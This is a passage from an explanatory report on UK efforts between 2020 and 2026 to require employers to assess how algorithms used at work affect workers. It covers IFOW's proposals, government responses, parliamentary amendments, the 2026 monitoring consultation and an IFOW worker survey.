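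In another example, which bears on the worry about duplicated paperwork, an employer buying software that writes job descriptions completes a single algorithmic impact assessment that also meets the requirements for a data protection impact assessment. A legal duty could also have allowed a combined assessment. The employer consults potential applicants, who point out that the wording may put some people off, and arranges for a trained employee to review every advertisement.

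The UK government listed IFOW's assessment tool as a resource, alongside a Microsoft template and a guide to data ethics. This was useful recognition, but the government described a narrower assessment than IFOW's, covering matters such as data protection, accessibility and bias. For systems already running, the government advised repeated performance tests, bias audits and a way for people to report problems.

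The guidance is voluntary beyond what existing law requires. Employers "should" assess the impact and "should consider" the suggested checks, and the government accepted that some would have the resources to cover only the areas of highest risk. An employer that skips the algorithmic assessment may still breach equality or data protection law. In March 2026 a minister answering a question about AI in hiring still pointed to this guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2026).

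### IFOW's requests and the government's answers

The requests below come from IFOW's public statements between 2020 and 2023, not from its submission. They exclude the proposed duty on regulators to have due regard, because IFOW had noted but not requested it.

| What IFOW had asked for | What the government answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity and resources for regulators | A £10 million fund for skills and tools | Accepted |
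| More powers for regulators | A review of gaps in their powers and remits | Deferred |
| An Accountability for Algorithms Act | No general law; possible rules for developers of the most capable models | Refused for the time being |
| An employer duty to assess effects on workers | No direct response; voluntary guidance on recruitment | Unanswered |
| Advance notice to people about AI used at work | Compulsory transparency records for government departments; more study of other measures | Deferred for private employers |
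| Consultation of workers over AI systems | No proposal | Unanswered |
| Impact assessments and a role for workers in pilots | A pilot advice service for companies developing AI | Unanswered |

The fund was IFOW's clearest success, but a modest one. An equal split among the 14 bodies that had to publish plans would have given each about £700,000.

The government never set out a case against requiring employers to assess their AI systems. Its general objections to early legislation apply to some extent, but it did not discuss such a duty for employers, as distinct from regulators or model developers. Its answer to the two respondents who wanted duties on companies in the market dealt only with regulators.

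The law firm Lewis Silkin saw a slight shift towards regulation in the reply, because ministers now accepted that legislation might eventually be necessary. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the TUC (2024), accused the government of "ducking this issue" and called for legislation specific to employment. Both descriptions are accurate, since the shift concerned AI developers and Nowak was talking about employers.

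IFOW continued to press for a duty through Parliament. On 25 March, the day the recruitment guidance came out, peers debated an IFOW-backed amendment to the data protection bill. The amendment would have required organisations making high-risk decisions about work to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce harm.

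## Attempts to make workplace assessments law, 2024 to 2026

Peers tried and failed to add a compulsory algorithmic impact assessment to two government bills, one in 2024 under the Conservatives and one in 2025 under Labour.

### The data protection bill, March 2024

Lord Bassam presented the March 2024 amendment for Labour, then in opposition. It would have added a section to the Data Protection Act 2018. In a speech that IFOW later republished, he said the duty should cover high-risk uses of personal data, meaning those that significantly affected access to employment, pay, contract terms, health, training, equal opportunities or rights of association. IFOW's 2020 briefing had left this threshold undefined. Rota software that caused some home carers to lose eight hours a week would very probably have qualified.

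An employer above the threshold would have had to complete the assessment, act on it, involve workers and their representatives, and disclose at least a summary. People could then have asked for more information. Like other data protection duties, this duty would not have bound most software vendors directly, whereas IFOW's proposed Accountability for Algorithms Act would have.

The Lords debated the amendment in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection can stop a change. Two months later Rishi Sunak called a general election and the bill lapsed.

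### The TUC's model bill, April 2024

Between the debate and the election, the TUC published a complete draft law on AI at work, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted it with advice from a committee that met three times. IFOW sat on the committee, as did techUK, which represents technology companies, and a cross-party group of MPs.

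The draft would have required employers to consult unions about high-risk AI, explain how their systems worked, and let job applicants and workers ask a person to review an AI decision. It would also have protected people against unfair dismissal by AI and banned emotion recognition. In the TUC's *UK is "losing race against time" to regulate AI in the workplace*, Anna Thomas of IFOW praised two provisions, collective access to data and "a duty to conduct ongoing impact assessment". IFOW had been asking for both since 2020.

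YouGov polled working adults for the TUC and found that 69 per cent thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, though respondents did not have to weigh what this would cost their employers.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 did not adopt the model bill. In the King's Speech that month, it promised to seek legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Like the previous government's plans for such models, this would have left out most employers. IFOW briefed Lord Hannett, a Labour peer, who asked ministers on 30 July how regulation would deal with AI's effects on work.

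### The Employment Rights Bill, 2025

In June 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled three amendments to Labour's Employment Rights Bill, drawing on IFOW's research. The amendments appear in IFOW's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025). Peers table probing amendments mainly to make ministers explain their plans.

Employers would have had to complete a "workplace AI risk and impact assessment" before developing or introducing a system that might significantly affect employment rights or conditions. They would have had to repeat it at least every 12 months, after any substantial change to the system, and whenever there was evidence of unforeseen harm. Each assessment would have recorded the system's purpose and the employer's chosen methods and metrics. Employers would also have had to consult the people likely to be affected and their representatives. The Fair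 Work Agency, a new enforcement body for employment rights, would have issued guidance within six months.

Clement-Jones's version was more precise than Bassam's about when employers had to reassess, but less clear about what they had to do next. Bassam's amendment required reasonable measures to reduce harm. Clement-Jones described his as requiring an employer to identify the measures it had taken, so a company that had taken none could perhaps have recorded that and carried on. IFOW understood the scheme to include a duty to respond to emerging risks, so the drafting may have fallen short of the intention.

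The definition of AI was also unclear in borderline cases. The amendment covered systems that infer how to produce an output from the input they receive, which might exclude a rota program that follows fixed rules. But the explanatory note described any engineered system that generates outputs "using algorithmic techniques", which would include the program.

Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that data protection law already required employers to inform workers about significant decisions made entirely by machine, and that a data bill then before Parliament contained more safeguards. She also said the government had kept workplace AI out of the Employment Rights Bill so that it could consult properly on a new technology, and that IFOW would be welcome to contribute. Labour had been ready to legislate for a similar duty 15 months earlier, when it was in opposition, though consulting first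 is a respectable reason for delay.

Clement-Jones tabled the assessment again on 21 July and asked for a timetable. In the same debate, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposed putting many of the 2023 white paper's principles into law for workers whose employers use AI (*Employment Rights Bill Debate*). His proposal came closest to giving the principles the legal basis that the previous government had withheld in 2024.

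Holmes also complained that ministers preferred to regulate AI field by field, yet told him it was the wrong bill whenever he proposed AI amendments to one about products, data or employment. He thought recruitment would suffer most because it has no regulator of its own. This slightly overstates the gap, since the data protection and equality regulators both cover hiring, though neither is responsible for recruitment as a whole.

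Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act in December 2025 without the assessments or the principles.

### New rules on automated decisions

Parliament did change the law on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which began as the data bill Jones had mentioned. Under the old rule, an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to a machine only if a contract made this necessary, another law allowed it or the person explicitly consented. The Act replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection regulation, which generally permit such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

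The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring at work, describes the safeguards for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which at work could include promotion, dismissal and the allocation of shifts. An organisation making such a decision must give people information about it and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the outcome.

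If the home-care company's software ranks carers and assigns the shifts itself, the carers probably have these rights. They also have them if a manager approves the list without looking at it, because token oversight does not count as human involvement. But if the manager really considers the ranking before deciding, the safeguards do not apply, even if the score still determines most of the decisions.

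The Act therefore gave employers more freedom to automate and gave workers remedies they can use only after a decision is made. It kept the data protection impact assessment, which the lapsed 2024 bill would have replaced.

### The AI Growth Lab and IFOW's position

The promised AI bill had not appeared by December 2025, and IFOW turned to the AI Growth Lab, a scheme the government was pursuing. It would let companies test AI products under supervision while the government relaxed particular rules.

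IFOW welcomed the government's promise to treat employment law as a red line, but it suggested reviewing the rules on redundancy. Its case studies with employers indicated that these rules, including the duty to consult, may discourage firms from discussing the redesign of jobs early on. The suggestion was unusual for an organisation that had spent five years asking for more consultation, although IFOW's aim was to start those conversations sooner.

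IFOW also wanted to use the Lab to try out possible new laws where none existed. Its Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment could form the basis for supervising participating companies, which would give up intellectual property protections that stopped the Lab from inspecting their systems. An independent body would run at least some of the work, since firms may hide problems from a regulator that could later penalise them. IFOW said that 53 per cent of businesses relied entirely on AI tools from other companies, so testing the vendor alone would miss what happened in the workplace.

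In 2023 Thomas had asked Parliament for an obligation on employers generally. IFOW's December 2025 response applied the assessment only to companies that joined the Lab, and its January 2025 response to the government's AI action plan (IFOW, 2025) did not ask for any new law. IFOW is more likely to have changed tactics than to have given up on a legal duty. The December response answered a government question about a testing scheme, and only six months before it IFOW had backed compulsory assessments in the Lords. There was no AI bill to amend, and an experiment could build evidence for a later law.

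### The 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring

Before the 2024 election, Labour made a separate promise that "at a minimum" employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, according to the TUC's *Make Work Pay*. Lord Leong (2025) repeated the commitment in *Employment*, a written answer to Parliament, in September 2025.

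The consultation that Jones had promised opened on 8 July 2026 and closed on 30 September. It covered any digital tool that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers or to make decisions about them, including software without AI. It would therefore cover the fixed-rule rota program that earlier definitions might have missed, if the program used such information. But the government now presented the duty to negotiate as one of three options, and said that no intervention at all "remains a legitimate outcome".

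| Option | What employers would have to do | What workers could do if an employer ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice | Nothing beyond existing law, but tribunals would take the code into account | Win a different claim, such as discrimination, and seek up to 25 per cent more compensation |
| Duty to consult and negotiate | Hold talks with a union or elected representatives, with a view to agreement | Bring a tribunal claim over the failure |
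| Guidance | Nothing beyond existing law | Nothing new |

A carer who won £8,000 for indirect discrimination could receive up to £10,000 if her employer had unreasonably ignored the code. The code would not help carers who never discovered the score. The duty to negotiate would require the company to discuss the software before using it, though it could still go ahead without agreement.

The government worried that a duty would burden small firms and be hard to apply to constantly updated software. The second concern is serious, and the 2025 amendments had offered a partial answer by requiring a new assessment each year and after substantial changes. None of the three options would require an algorithmic impact assessment.

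Ministers also lacked good evidence on the scale of the problem. Estimates of the share of employers that monitor staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, probably because surveys define monitoring differently. On 3 December 2026, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026

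On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, revived the call for a general AI law. It had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Unlike the all-party group that backed IFOW in 2021, it is an official committee, and the government is expected to answer its reports within two months.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law was "patchy and confused" and let powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their products. The committee had heard of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

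In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill that imposed stricter duties on riskier systems. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose when and how they used AI that could significantly affect people. The riskiest permitted systems would need approval in advance, and a new independent regulator could punish breaches. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards on automated decisions.

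IFOW had asked for several of these measures in 2020, including duties along the whole supply chain. An employer that deployed a high-risk system would have a legal duty to examine it. But the committee defined the risk as a risk to human rights, such as equality and privacy, while IFOW's assessment also covers pay, hours and autonomy. A system that gave every carer an unpredictable rota, without discriminating or misusing data, might pass the committee's test but fail IFOW's.

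The government's reply was due on 14 November. Three days later, ten campaigners and academics wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that it had not arrived. The Open Rights Group published their letter, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), on 1 December with the complaint still in it. The closest the government had come to an answer was a letter from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to a different committee on 23 September. Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without promising a bill or ruling one out.

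### IFOW's survey of 5,000 workers

Eight days after the committee reported, IFOW published *Governing the Innovation Ecosystem*, a study by Magdalena Soffia and four colleagues of how workers experience automation. They used survey data from more than 5,000 working adults in the UK to compare people's exposure to different kinds of automation with the rights they believed they had at work and their access to a union or other representation.

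Workers who thought they had stronger rights were more likely to use technology that extended what they could do and left them in control, and less likely to experience some forms of monitoring and algorithmic control. Black, Caribbean and African workers reported more exposure to monitoring and algorithmic management than white workers did. Many of the differences between groups remained after the researchers accounted for the technologies people used.

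These results cannot show what a new legal duty would do. The researchers measured perceived rights, and two people with the same legal protection may answer differently because one has had training or works alongside a union representative. Causation could also run the other way, since someone whose employer watches her constantly may conclude that she has few rights. Seniority could explain part of the pattern too, because senior staff tend to have more freedom in their work and more confidence with their employer.

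A better test would compare similar workplaces with and without the duty. If Parliament adopted one of the 2026 options, it would apply in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved. Researchers could then compare how employers behaved in the two places before and after the change. The survey is more useful for showing who faces intrusive systems, and it suggests that workers may gain little from rights they do not know they have.

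Access to a union was associated with stronger perceived rights, but other ways of consulting staff did not necessarily protect people from harmful automation. This result was awkward for IFOW, whose own assessment relies on employers consulting their workers, whether or not there is a union. It weakens the case for an assessment that an employer runs alone, but it does not prove that consultation fails, because companies with the most intrusive systems may have set up staff forums in response to complaints.

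IFOW's recommendations also shifted toward union rights. It called for a statutory right to bargain collectively over AI at work and for union access to workplaces that use AI or monitoring technology. The TUC had made similar demands in 2023, when IFOW put more weight on assessment. The published summary presents the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a way for government to gather information about automation, and its explicit calls for new statutory rights concern unions.

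### The law in December 2026

No Act requires British employers to assess how an algorithm affects pay, hours or the quality of work. The 2023 white paper's five principles still have no statutory force, and regulators have no general duty to consider them. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a law firm's guide to employment reforms, confirms that the Employment Rights Act does not contain the planned measures on surveillance.

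The home-care company's existing duties under data protection and equality law apply even if a vendor designed the score. Health and safety law may also require it to consult staff if the rota creates risks to their health.

The carers can also ask for a standing agreement on information and consultation. The request needs support from 2 per cent of the workforce and at least 15 employees, so 15 of the 400 would have to sign. The agreement could give them a regular forum to ask about the software, but they would have to organise it themselves, and the company could switch the score on first.
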